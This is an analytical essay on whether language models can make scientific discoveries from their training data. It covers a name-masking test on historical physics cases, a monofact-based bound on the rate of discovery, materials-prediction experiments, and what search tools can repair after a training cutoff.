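A model that has read about Einstein can recount his reasoning without being able to reason that way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of the difference. A model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing physics, as Einstein did when he discarded the undetectable ether that Hendrik Lorentz had kept. Guessing would score 50%. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones. The researchers either showed the real names, replaced every name, or replaced every name and left out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted.

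| Case | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All (60 trials per column) | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Accuracy on relativity stayed at 100% with the names hidden because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies it whatever the symbols are called. On the other four cases, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials, or 35%. The overall 48% therefore combines one case that the model recognized with four where it did no better than guessing.

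The researchers conclude that on these cases the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer instead of judging it. That explanation doesn't fit the invented cases well, because the model could hardly have read about them, yet hiding the names lowered its score from 83% to 25%. Meaningful names may make any problem easier to follow, and the researchers acknowledge that renaming things also changes models' scores on school arithmetic. The test used one fairly small model and five cases, so it is more useful as a warning about using famous discoveries as exam questions than as a measure of what models can do.

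### A bound on discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues try to calculate, more generally, how often a model can make discoveries from its training data. They start from a method by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose 1,000 laboratory reports each describe one alloy, and 200 of those alloys appear in only one report. The chance that the next report describes a new alloy is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If every alloy had appeared many times, a new one would be unlikely.

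Facts that appear exactly once are called monofacts, and $\hat\mu$ is their number divided by the number of documents. Kalai and Vempala had used this number to show that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, has to make some false statements. Their theory treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which left practically no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible, each with a probability between *α* and *β* of being true. Leaving out corrections for calibration error and sample size, the chance that a given output is a discovery satisfies

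$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\hat\mu\;\le\;P(\text{discovery})\;\le\;\beta\,\hat\mu$$

where *ρ* is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. With $\hat\mu$ = 0.2, *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.6, between 0.8% and 10% of outputs would be discoveries. Each would come with between one and nine plausible falsehoods on average.

The proof assumes that every training document contains one statement, that all of these statements are true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Only the last assumption is realistic. The method also treats the documents as random draws from a fixed source, so it assumes a discovery is something the same source might well have produced next. That is reasonable for one more alloy in a database, but not for general relativity, which wasn't the next item in a series. The researchers also admit that nobody knows *α* or *β* for a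 real science.

Even if the assumptions held, the bound would limit the chance that each output is a discovery, not the total number of discoveries. A system that is right once in 10,000 attempts will make about 100 discoveries in a million attempts, as long as there is a way to identify them. A proof checker can do this for theorems, but alloys have to be made and tested.

The experiments support the trend better than they support the formula. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two open models on materials listed in a database by November 2024, then had them propose materials that first appeared in it by September 2025. They varied how many training examples came from combinations of elements that occurred only once. Models trained on more of these examples got more of the later materials exactly right, even when the number of different combinations was held constant. The trend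 disappeared when the models went through the same data three or five times. A task about editing DNA also showed the trend.

These discoveries were limited. The prompt included the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed, so the model only had to work out the formula. One stage of training also used reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, so not all of the training text predates the cutoff. The researchers also counted rare combinations of elements, whereas the theorem is about individual facts.

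### What search can repair

A cutoff leaves a model with outdated facts. The model also lacks discoveries that people could have made from the existing record, and evidence that nobody had collected. Of these problems, search tools or documents in the prompt are best suited to fixing outdated facts. If heads of government stay in office for five years on average and leave at a steady rate, about a third of a model's answers about who governs will be wrong two years after its cutoff. A current news page can correct each of these answers, provided that the model searches for it and relies on it over its memory. Many facts, such as the melting point of lead, don't change and need no such correction.

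Search can also supply a discovery published since the cutoff, though a model may not be able to use it just from reading about it. The models trained on pre-1931 text were shown example programs and still couldn't write anything longer than a line or two. If nobody has made the discovery, search can at most bring together the facts it depends on, and the model has to reason out the rest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives examples of such reasoning from particle physics, including the prediction of the charm quark. Theorists proposed it to cancel certain unwanted effects in their equations, several years before experiments found it in 1974.

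Documents can't supply evidence that nobody has collected. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, while his finished theory gives about 1.75. A very capable model whose training text stopped in 1911 might have derived both figures, and Mercury's orbit would have been a reason to prefer the second. But its training text couldn't have included the measured angle, because astronomers first measured it during an eclipse in 1919. Today, a model with the same training text and a search tool would find the result in seconds.
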